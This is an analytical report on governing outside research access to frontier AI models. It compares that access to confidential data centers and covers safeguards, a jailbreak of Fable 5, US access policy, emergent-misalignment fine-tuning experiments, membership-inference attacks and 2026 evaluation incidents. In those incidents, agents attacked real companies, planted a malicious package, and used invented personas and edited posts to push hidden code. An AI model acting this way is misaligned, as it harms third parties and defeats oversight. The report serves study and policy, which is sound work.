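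Anthropic has kept this division in later versions. By November 2026, Fable and Mythos had reached version 5.2, and organizations could apply for access to Mythos through two verification programs, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. Fable still blocked penetration testing (authorized attempts to break into a system) and most biology research tasks, although Anthropic counted about 55% fewer blocks than with the previous version, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Fable and Mythos perform almost identically where the classifiers seldom intervene. On one test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

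A statistical agency also sometimes offers two versions of the same data, a public file with the details blurred and a confidential file with the details intact. Someone who has only the public file can't undo the blurring. Fable, by contrast, still has the dangerous capability behind its classifiers, and a user who gets around them can use some of it.

### Harm without copying

A controlled setting prevented a leak like LLaMA's because Glasswing partners never received the model's weights and so could not post them. It protects much less against harmful use of the model inside the setting.

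Suppose an engineer at a partner company asks Mythos to examine a widely used piece of free software. The model replies with the location of a flaw and ten lines of code that exploit it. She can send this to the people who maintain the software, sell it to a criminal, or use it herself. She could leave with only the essential point memorized, as she could with a payroll figure. In some cases she would not need to take anything away, because a model that can run code against a network could carry out the attack during the session.

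Output checking would not help much either. A disclosure officer can refuse a table with only one firm in a cell without knowing the economist's intentions. But a reviewer cannot tell from the ten lines whether the engineer means to repair the flaw or exploit it. Refusing all such answers would make the program pointless, because the partners are there to find flaws.

By default, Anthropic keeps what Mythos users type and receive for 30 days to monitor for misuse. It can then withdraw access from a user who behaves suspiciously, which it couldn't do if the model file had leaked. Monitoring is more promising against a long project than a single question. Someone who wants help with every stage of making a pathogen might have to ask hundreds of questions over several weeks, and a pattern could emerge, whereas a single question about a software flaw looks like ordinary work.

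Monitoring also creates a confidentiality problem that a research data center doesn't have. Staff who watch the economist at her terminal see records their agency already holds, but a bank that uses Mythos to search its own systems for weaknesses reveals the unrepaired ones to Anthropic. Some customers had therefore arranged for Anthropic to keep none of their data, and eligible ones could continue that arrangement for Mythos 5.2 until a new system was ready. Anthropic says the new system will run automated checks on prompts and answers stored on the customer's side.

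*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, sorts the security risks of outside evaluation into seven categories, ranging from theft of the model to accidental exposure. The report draws on consultations with 39 experts, and Google supported the project. Several of the categories are familiar from data centers, such as accounts that stay open after a study has ended. A stolen password is one of the seven, and is more serious for a hosted model than for a physical room because the thief can use the model from anywhere without possessing it. The report treats weaponization as a possible result of the seven risks rather than as a separate category. That makes sense for a study of security failures, but the engineer who sells a flaw may have used her own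 password and followed every security rule until she sold it.

Harm of this kind, unlike disclosure, has a limit, because the ten lines of code stop working once the maintainers repair the flaw and users install the repair. This is why defenders get a head start, and there is some evidence that it works. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, told Help Net Security that each round of scanning with Claude models had left fewer and subtler bugs in the Firefox browser. He also said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the previous version's discovery figures, so the supply of flaws had not run out. But a head start for 200 organizations leaves out everyone else. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks argued to Help Net Security in June that access for so few barely helps the industry, and that defenders can keep up with attackers only when everyone can test their own code. His argument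 is good for software flaws, which can be repaired within days, but weaker for biology, where the closest thing to a repair is a vaccine, which takes far longer.

### How much risk does research access add?

Only the Census Bureau and its sworn researchers may see the economist's records, so almost all the disclosure risk from her project is new. But the public can already use a version of a model such as Fable, so a research program adds only the risk from what its members can do that they couldn't do with the public version.

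A rough formula makes this clearer. Let n be the number of people in the program and q the share of them who would try to misuse the model. Let s be the share of such attempts that would have failed because of the public version's safeguards. If every attempt succeeds without safeguards, the program adds about

n × q × s

successful misuses. Take 1,000 researchers, one in 100,000 of whom has bad intentions, and safeguards that stop 95% of attempts. The program adds 0.0095 misuses, or about one for every hundred such programs. If ten million people use the public version and are no more or less honest than the researchers, 100 of them will try to misuse it and five will succeed. All these figures are invented, but the comparison shows why someone worried about misuse might reasonably pay more attention to the public release than to the researchers.

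The risk that the program adds depends on s. If the safeguards stopped nobody, s would be zero and the program would add no risk, because every attacker could get the same help from the public version. As the safeguards improve, the program accounts for more of the total risk. With safeguards that stop 99.99% of attempts, the ten million public users would produce 0.01 successful misuses, and the 1,000 researchers would roughly double that. For confidential records, s is close to one because the public has no usable version of the file. Records and models therefore differ most when the public safeguards are poor. A provider that claims to have excellent safeguards has more reason to be careful about who may use the model without them.

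The formula also leaves out a good deal. Vetting should lower q, but a program that offers an unrestricted model may attract exactly the people it wants to keep out, and n does not count a criminal who steals a researcher's password. Misuse of a model without safeguards may be far worse than misuse that slips past them. The formula also fits poorly when researchers get something other than fewer refusals. The public cannot read Fable's activations, so s would be one for any misuse that required them, but it is unclear how many people could use activations to do harm that they could not do with the model's answers.

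In June 2026 Anthropic and the U.S. government had to judge an addition of this kind. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company gave other models the same tasks, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no capability unique to Mythos-class models.

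This is a sound way to measure marginal risk, and it is much cheaper than the experiment with thousands of people that a formal guarantee would require. But it covers only the examples in one report. A technique that produced an easy exploit might also have produced a hard one if the Amazon researchers had tried. Anthropic also had an obvious interest in the result. The company nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also made Fable refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

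Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, the techniques that get a model past its safeguards. The first of its four criteria is how much more a jailbreak lets the user do than existing tools, including weaker models, already allow. This is the jailbreak's marginal risk. The others are how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs to make it work, and how easily other people could find it. A reviewer of research results could use the same four criteria, for example to decide whether a paper may print a prompt in full. She would at least know what to argue about, though she would not have a number she could add up over several papers.

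### Fewer safeguards for evaluators

The strongest reason to give outsiders a model with fewer safeguards is testing. A tester who asks Fable for help with a cyberattack and is refused learns only about the classifiers. To find out what someone who stole or jailbroke the model could get from it, the tester needs access without the classifiers.

Government testers often receive models with reduced or no safeguards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the U.S. Department of Commerce, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that developers frequently supplied such versions. Some private testers have had similar access. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, has said that OpenAI gave it GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards to test before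 release. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design, another outside tester, also examined the model behind Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released it.

Other outsiders have to qualify for a program meant for a particular profession. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February 2026, lets security specialists who verify their identity use its models for defensive work that the ordinary safeguards may block. Anthropic has similar verification programs for security teams and life scientists. Neither company appears to have a comparable program for people who study AI itself, although Fable's safeguards have also restricted some AI research and development work. In mid-2026, Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their users, did not have a version of Fable without those restrictions.

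A bank's security team may use Mythos every day to produce working exploits, while a group that wants to know how often the model lies has to use the version that refuses. That is odd if access is restricted to reduce risk. The bank has a better claim to the dangerous capability, since it needs to find flaws in its own systems. But the second group may not need that capability, only to have a filter removed that wrongly blocks its harmless questions. A research data center would handle this through the project application, and researchers don't have to belong to a particular industry to apply.

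### What the U.S. government approves

No American law requires a company to get permission before it releases a model or gives outsiders access to one. In 2026, the government still gained considerable influence over who gets access to the most capable models.

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directs several agencies to create a classified test of cyber capabilities, and the head of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they offer it to other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days of access, according to the technology site Tom's Hardware. Participation is voluntary, and the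 order states that nothing in it authorizes a license or a mandatory review.

The arrangement reverses the roles at a research data center. The company owns the model, and the agency is the first outsider given access and must protect the company's confidential information. Under the order, the trusted partners are meant to promote secure innovation and make critical infrastructure safer. Independent research on the models is not among their stated purposes.

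Ten days later, on June 12, the government went beyond requests. After learning of the Amazon report, it placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which required Anthropic to keep the models from foreign nationals, even inside the United States. The German broadcaster DW reported that this included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. A research data center could probably have complied the same afternoon, because it investigates everyone it lets in.

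The government and Anthropic disagreed about why this happened. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic said the bypass involved only routine defensive work, and that CAISI had tested its safeguards and found them extremely strong. The official spoke anonymously and the company was defending its product, so neither account settles the matter. On June 26 the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of U.S. organizations, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. It had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to DW. For about two weeks, the government decided whether anybody could use a particular model, and for a few days it decided which organizations could. It used export law, not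 the voluntary framework it had ordered at the start of the month.

The administration finished that framework in August but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had still not published the text in September. An economist who wants to use Census Bureau records can look up the criteria, forms and penalties before she applies, but an organization that hopes to become a trusted partner has had no such document to consult.

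The government's own testers have also been in a weak position. CAISI, since renamed CAISSI to include the word "superintelligence", receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has had no permanent director since the last one resigned after a few months, and in August members of Congress began asking why it had stopped publishing its safety reports on certain AI systems. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. Critics fear that officials could change or suppress the center's findings to please the industry, while others think being closer to the president might bring it more money.

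In early November the vice chair of the president's task force on AI said the task force would publish, within a week or two, all the rules that apply to American AI laboratories, according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. On November 10 two members of Congress, Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler, introduced a bill that would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before release. The agency would have 30 days to examine each model, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could go ahead with the release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

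The bill would give the NSA a formal power to delay a release, but according to MeriTalk it gives university researchers and private evaluators no right of access. Its prospects are hard to judge because Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote on December 1, in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, that it was still unclear what they would do about AI. Until Congress acts, a researcher who wants to study an unreleased American model has to persuade its developer to grant access, and the developer may first want to know the government's view.

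## The emergent misalignment experiments: when the research result is itself a model

A researcher who fine-tunes a model ends up with another model, which is much harder to check than the page of coefficients an economist takes home from a research data center. In one of the best-known studies of this kind, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe experiments first made public in February 2025. They altered GPT-4o through OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service, so they did not depend on a special research channel. OpenAI contributed credits toward the computing.

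### From insecure code to harmful advice

The training data consisted of 6,000 requests for programming help, each with a reply that contained a security flaw and no warning. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code also lets anyone on the computer alter the copy. The requests never mention security. After training, the model responded to new programming requests with insecure code more than 80% of the time, as the researchers had intended.

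Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a narrow task and did not expect its answers on other subjects. They asked it eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world and how to make money quickly. It suggested that one bored user take expired medicine and that a user fed up with a husband hire a killer. About 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were harmful, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's. With GPT-4.1, a newer model, the rate rose to about 50%. The researchers used the term "emergent misalignment" for this effect, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions.

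According to the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, another copy of GPT-4o gave each answer separate scores from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. The researchers discarded answers that scored below 50 for coherence and counted the remaining answers as misaligned if they scored below 30 for alignment. The 20% figure therefore depends on these cutoffs and on the eight questions the researchers chose. They acknowledge that such tests may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice.

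To find the cause, the researchers also trained comparison models. A model trained on secure answers to the same requests behaved normally, so programming data alone did not explain the effect. A model trained to comply with harmful requests did so but did not show the same broad misbehavior. The researchers trained a third model on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for flawed code, for example for teaching. That model also gave ordinary answers to the eight questions. The researchers concluded that the apparent intention behind the code mattered more than the code itself.

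Another of their datasets, which they describe in the version that *Nature* published in January 2026, looks even less dangerous. The researchers told GPT-4o to be evil and had it continue lists of numbers. They then removed the instruction and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the resulting 14,927 lists. Many of the lists contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, but a reviewer who read them all would find no advice and no dangerous sentences. The fine-tuned model still gave harmful answers, most often when a question had the same format as the training data.

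### What later studies added

Other groups soon produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips on extreme sports. Betley and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Turner and others that found it in open chat models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights, at rates of up to 40%. Researchers call such models "model organisms" because, like fruit flies in biology, they are easy to produce and study.

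Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for the mechanism in a model with 3 billion weights in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* They trained three copies on harmful advice, one each for medicine, finance and sports. In each copy they identified the five attention heads (small components that carry information from one part of a text to another) most closely linked to the misbehavior. When they replaced the output of those five heads with the original model's, the rate of harmful answers fell from 51% to 13% in the financial copy and from 39% to 23% in the medical one. Replacing other, randomly chosen heads had much less effect. They used only nine questions, so the exact figures are uncertain. The experiment requires access to the model's internals, which customers of OpenAI's fine-tuning service did not have.

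Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that an altered model can pass the standard test questions and still misbehave when a question resembles its training data. They trained GPT-4o on recipes in which the fish dishes, a fifth of the total, contained poison. The model gave no harmful answers to the standard questions. When a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were harmful, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip. The researchers also trained models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were harmful. When they told the model to format its answers like code, the rate rose to 25%.

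They also corrected the third comparison in the original study. After GPT-4.1 was trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching, it seemed harmless until a question mentioned an educational purpose, and then it misbehaved too. The apparent intention behind the code may still matter, but the comparison is weaker evidence for this than it seemed in 2025.

### Which results to publish

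A study like this produces a paper, training data, code and an altered model. Betley and colleagues published everything except the altered GPT-4o, which they could not publish because they never had its weights.

The paper is probably most useful to developers. A company that trains a model to write insecure code for testing its own defenses now knows to check the model's other behavior too. But a saboteur could also learn from it that slipping one kind of bad example into a company's training data might make the whole model misbehave, and it is hard to see how anyone could warn developers without revealing this. Betley and colleagues add that customers who use fine-tuning to undo safeguards may be harder to catch than providers had assumed, because the training data need not contain every harmful behavior providers look for.

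Publishing the data made the later correction possible, since Dubiński and colleagues could train new models on the same examples. The added risk from publishing it seems small, because flawed code is easy to find and anyone can generate more with another model. The risk would be larger for a dataset of working attacks on current software. Other scientists need the study's fine-tuning and evaluation code to repeat it exactly, and that code probably gives an attacker little that public tutorials do not.

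The misaligned model would be a poor tool for a criminal, even though it looks like the most dangerous item. The models trained on insecure code usually still refused explicit requests for help with something harmful, and they gave their worst answers to innocent questions. Someone planning a fraud wants a competent, obedient assistant, so the comparison model that Betley and colleagues trained to comply with harmful requests would suit that person better. A reviewer who focused on the headline result might withhold the misaligned model and release the one more useful to criminals as a mere control. The misaligned model could still hurt people if someone passed it off as an ordinary assistant and users followed its medical advice.

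For a small open model, publishing the training data comes close to publishing the altered model. Haseeb and Tahir used the data from the 2025 study by Turner and others to train their own copies of an open model, and the medical copy took 397 training steps. Withholding the finished weights would have done little to protect the public or hinder research, except that researchers who repeat the training get a slightly different model.

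### Testing a model that nobody can read

An output checker can read a table and count the firms behind each cell. A model's weights are billions of numbers, and she cannot identify which of them make the model recommend expired medicine. She can compare the altered weights with the originals to see which numbers changed, but she cannot tell from this how the model will behave.

A common way to fine-tune, called LoRA, makes the change smaller but no easier to read. It leaves the original weights alone and adds a correction to them. If W is the table of weights in one layer of the model, the altered layer is

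W′ = W + s · B · A

where A and B are much thinner tables that the training fills in, and s is a fixed scaling number. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With the thickness (or rank) of 32 that Haseeb and Tahir used, A and B together hold about 262,000. A checker cannot read these either, so she has to test the model.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar et al., 2026) offers the best picture so far of what thorough testing would involve. Its test, EMERGE, has 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehavior, including deception, discrimination and help with weapons of mass destruction. The model answers each open-ended item ten times, and two other AI models grade the answers. Items on the same subject as the training data do not count, because a model trained on bad medical advice will give bad medical advice. The researchers also compare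 most of the altered models with a control trained on the same requests with good answers, and they check whether the altered model has merely become less competent.

For each behavior, let r be the share of the original model's answers that show it, and r′ the share for the altered model. The score is

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets each, producing 104 altered models. Their score, Δ, measures how far fine-tuning moves a model from its starting point toward the worst possible result. For example, a model that deceives in 50% of its answers before fine-tuning and 75% afterwards has moved half of the way, so Δ = 0.5. The average score ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The researchers suspect that the fine-tuning reached less of Qwen3.8-27B because of its unusual design. A checker who sees a score near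 zero therefore cannot be sure whether the model is robust to the training or the training did not work.

She would often have drawn the wrong conclusion from the original eight questions. On average, the models trained on insecure code had a rate of zero on those questions but scored 0.18 for discrimination. Among pairs of altered models with identical rates on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of misbehavior. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also describes the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions.

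Even a test of this size can miss a behavior that depends on a cue. If one question in 10,000 contains the cue, a test of 3,202 randomly chosen questions has only about a 27% chance of including it. The checker can do much better if she knows what the model was trained on. Someone who has seen the poisoned recipes will ask about fish, and someone who has seen the lists of numbers can ask questions in the same format, even though the lists themselves look harmless. A controlled setting would help because it can record exactly which data the researcher used, so the checker wouldn't have to guess from the finished model alone.

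### Models trained on patient records

Research data centers have some experience with this problem, because medical researchers train models on patient records inside trusted research environments and then want to take the models out. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) concluded that such models did not fit the existing checks. *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* (Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues, 2023) explains why.

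Checkers usually release regression coefficients after a brief look, because in practice the coefficients reveal nothing about any one person. A trained model also consists of numbers estimated from many records, but it can have millions of them, in a file that people cannot read. Some types of model also store a few of the original records as part of their normal operation. A dishonest researcher could hide a medical image in the file. Even if the researcher is honest, an attacker may be able to use the model to reconstruct something close to a patient's photograph, and Ritchie and colleagues say there is no agreed rule for how close is too close.

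Membership inference is an attack that tests whether a particular person's record was in the training data. It works because models tend to fit the examples they have seen better than new ones. Suppose that an HIV clinic trains a model to predict which patients will need a hospital bed. An attacker knows a woman's age and blood pressure and that she was in the hospital last year, and he wants to know whether she was a patient at the clinic. He trains many models of his own on similar data, half of them with her record and half without. The models that had her record predict her hospital stay with about 95% confidence, and the others with about 70%. He then enters her details into the clinic's model, notes its confidence c, and calculates

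Λ = p(c | her record was in the data) / p(c | it was not)

If c is 94%, the ratio is large, and he concludes that she was a patient. He has learned something highly confidential without seeing any records.

British researchers have developed ways to check for this before a model leaves. GRAIMATTER, an eight-month project in 2022, published *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022), which says the project aimed to provide reassurance that the data stay confidential. A follow-up project, SACRO, built software for checking routine tables, plots and statistical models. *A multi-language toolkit for the semi-automated checking of research outputs* (2022) presents this software as an aid to human checkers rather than a replacement for them. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) describes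 a companion package for machine learning.

The package warns researchers before training if they have chosen settings that tend to make a model memorize its data. After training, it runs simulated attacks on the model, one of which uses the likelihood ratio above. Another assumes that the attacker has far more information than a real attacker would have, including which records the researcher used for training and which she held back. This gives the center an estimate of the worst case, which it needs because it cannot recall a released model when somebody invents a better attack.

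In a third attack, the attacker tries to fill in a missing value in a patient's record, such as a diagnosis. The attacker enters every possible value into the model and guesses the one that produces the most confident prediction, or makes no guess if none stands out. Suppose the attacker guesses correctly for 12% of the patients in the training data and 4% of the patients the researcher held back. The ratio is 3, so the model is leaking information about the patients in its training data. If the attacker guesses correctly for 12% of both groups, the ratio is 1 and the model passes, because it reveals a general pattern that applies equally to patients outside the training data.

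This comparison makes the test good at detecting disclosure but useless for detecting dangerous ability. Suppose a researcher trains a model on a company's confidential records of software flaws, and it learns to find flaws in any program. If it does as well on new programs as on those in the records, it has memorized nothing and passes, even though a criminal would want exactly this model. A version that had only memorized the records would fail the privacy test but be much less use against other software. The 6,000 examples of insecure code used to train GPT-4o were synthetic and described no patient or firm, so even a perfect membership attack would have disclosed nothing confidential.

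Ritchie and colleagues treat the intended use of a model as a question about the project, which their article does not cover. That separation makes sense for a model that predicts demand for hospital beds, because a committee can judge its purpose in advance. It would have worked badly for the emergent misalignment experiments. A committee in 2024 would have seen a proposal to train a model on flawed code and had no reason to expect the model to give advice about hired killers, since even the researchers did not expect it.

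The data centers' experience is still useful. They have accepted that some results need to be tested by attacking them, and GRAIMATTER recommends that an expert in machine learning check the researcher's own assessment. Ritchie and colleagues also point out that trained models rarely leave a center, so staff have time to review each one at length. A center for AI research might not have that time if every study produced 104 models, although few researchers would need to take all of them out. The data centers' approach also lacks a measure of dangerous ability that works as well as the ratio does for disclosure.

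### Keeping the altered model on the provider's machines

A provider can avoid deciding whether to release an altered model by keeping it and offering only hosted access. OpenAI's service worked this way. The company had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason, since the weights of an altered GPT-4o are largely those of GPT-4o. In the medical case, though, the researcher usually built the model herself.

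The drawback is that others may be unable to repeat the study. Smith and colleagues make this complaint about trusted research environments that do not let trained models out. With a closed commercial model, other researchers could still repeat the study if they could buy the same training. Dubiński and colleagues did this, and their correction of the 2025 study shows why being able to repeat a study matters.

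OpenAI is closing that route. In May 2026 it stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organizations that had never run one, according to its page on retired models. In July it also excluded those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Active customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027. On January 14 OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, along with every fine-tuned version of them. Some customers may be able to keep access longer by arranging dedicated capacity, but everyone else will lose access to the models that Betley and colleagues studied.

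At the end of 2026, OpenAI's remaining fine-tuning customers can still train some older models. A customer wrote in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* that the choice had already narrowed to variants of GPT-4.1 and, for training by reward, o4-mini. According to a 2026 blog post by the software company Tessl, Google offered fine-tuning of Gemini through Vertex AI, and Amazon offered fine-tuning of Anthropic's Claude through Bedrock. OpenAI's service did not include its newest models, and the other two may not either, so a researcher would have to check which versions they offer.

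Open models are only a partial substitute. Researchers can use them to show that emergent misalignment exists and to study its mechanism, but not to confirm a figure for GPT-4o. The effect also varies too much between models to assume that one resembles another. The supplement to the *Nature* article cites two studies that found more of it in Qwen3-32B than in the smaller Qwen3-8B, and concludes that the effect grows with model size. Domingues and colleagues found slightly less in Qwen3-32B and no clear relationship with size across all eight models. They used a different measure and trained each model only once on each dataset, so the question remains open.

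If an altered model has a dangerous ability, keeping it on the provider's machines seems right, even if that makes replication somewhat harder. The provider should then have to keep it available for a fixed period, perhaps five years, and let other approved researchers question it. Storing the altered model may be cheap if the provider used a method like LoRA. Running it also requires the original model, and providers retire old models partly to avoid the expense of running them. But they could run one for a few weeks a year and let researchers book time. OpenAI has made no such commitment. An outside group that doubts the result about fish recipes can train its own copy only if it is already an active customer, and only until January 6. It then has eight days to question that copy.

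## The 2026 cyber evaluations: when the system under study acts outside the test

An AI agent is a model with tools for running programs and using a network, and it can work on a task for hours without further instructions. The payroll records in a research data center can't act on their own, and a fine-tuned model that only answers questions produces nothing until somebody asks one. In 2026, agents attacked real organizations during tests by outside evaluators, which nobody running the tests had intended.

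Most of these tests were capture-the-flag exercises, a standard way to measure how well a person or a model can break into computers. The evaluator builds a network for a fictional company, hides a piece of information (the flag) on one of its machines, and tells the model to retrieve it. Evaluators usually switch off the public version's cyber filters, so the exercise is safe only if the model cannot reach anything outside that network.

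### Anthropic's disclosure of July 30

Irregular, a security company that tests models for several developers, built the exercises in which Anthropic's models reached real organizations. The test environment was supposed to have no internet access, and the prompt told the models it had none. But a misunderstanding between the two companies left the environment connected to the internet. Neither company knew this at the time, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

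Three models broke into the systems of three organizations. In one exercise, the fictional company had the same name as a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target and attacked the real company instead. It obtained login credentials and entered a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public code library. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 outside systems installed it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. The third model, an internal research version, scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

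Anthropic discovered this by rereading old transcripts. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from one of its internal tests and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open models. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to start checking its own evaluations two days later. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had entered real systems. It notified the affected organizations on July 27, and the two it reached had not noticed anything.

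Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* similarly puts the rate at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. But evaluators run thousands of simulations before a single release. If every run had the same independent chance of one in 23,500, the probability of at least one such incident in 10,000 runs would be

1 − (1 − 1/23,500)^10,000 ≈ 0.35

Four of the six runs came from the same exercise, so it is wrong to assume the runs are independent. That is mildly encouraging, because an evaluator can find and fix one badly designed exercise.

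In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident to the company's first count. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems. Anthropic's first search had missed a set of transcripts. A much wider search, covering about 481 million transcripts, found nothing else as severe. The paper also reported that Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, which made that incident look worse than it had in the first account.

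### Meta, Google and the same evaluator

Irregular ran similar tests for other developers, whose models also acted outside the test. On August 5 Meta confirmed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had exploited a weakness in another company's systems during a capture-the-flag test. In a statement quoted in Willison (2026), *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, Meta blamed an error by Irregular that gave the model internet access. The public first heard of the incident from the press. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cited an unnamed person who said the model had also changed the company's internal systems. Meta did not name the company. Two days after Meta's confirmation, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta to ask how it contains models under test and how it authorizes weaker safeguards for them.

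Google's case took longer to become public. In May, during another of Irregular's exercises, a Gemini model entered the systems of three companies. One shared its name with the fictional target, and web searches led the model to the other two, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Irregular said it had told all affected developers in late July. Google confirmed the breaches only on September 18, after *The Wall Street Journal* reported them. The model reportedly took no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*), and Google said it had notified all three companies.

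Google said it did not need to announce the breaches because Gemini stopped each time and its safety checks had worked, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). This is a weak reason, since the model stopped only after entering three companies' systems. By contrast, the Census Bureau suspends an economist who emails an uncleared table even if the table reveals nothing.

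OpenAI's models had also been in Irregular's environment, and one of them broke into a real website that had the same name as the fictional target, according to OpenAI (2026). An Irregular spokesperson described the cases that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed as the same problem with the same environment. But The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* pointed out that Irregular's published account did not state the total number of incidents. Outsiders therefore have to take the reported rate on trust.

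### The British tests, with the internet on

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident, but it had given its agents internet access on purpose, so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. Between July 25 and 28, it ran a difficult exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

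In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. In another case, an agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and reused the accounts it left behind.

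AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on July 28, after the behavior had gone on for up to three days. Staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring because AISI had no system for watching the evaluation as it ran. AISI investigated and found no resulting harm in the outside world, but says that in several cases only an alert human prevented it.

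Ten runs in 122 is about one in 12, far above the rate in Anthropic's review, but the two figures are hard to compare. AISI's exercise was difficult, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed without going beyond the task. The prompt listed networks in and out of scope, according to OpenAI, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. But agents also went out of scope in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the exercise as intended.

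According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators wondered whether the companies' earlier disclosures were a stunt to advertise how powerful their models were. AISI's report makes this less likely, because AISI is a government body with no model to sell. GitHub, which hosted the open-source project, also confirmed that some of the actions had broken its rules. By contrast, the evaluator METR (2026) reported on August 31 that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. Its two notable security incidents that year involved outside attackers, who in one case stole a key for using public models.

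### The pause and the new conditions

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on July 23, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It restarted internal tests after a brief pause, but outside evaluators could not run cyber tests on its unreleased models for several weeks. By August 31 Anthropic had let them resume, according to Reuters. Axios reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) that Anthropic had also paused some higher-risk training.

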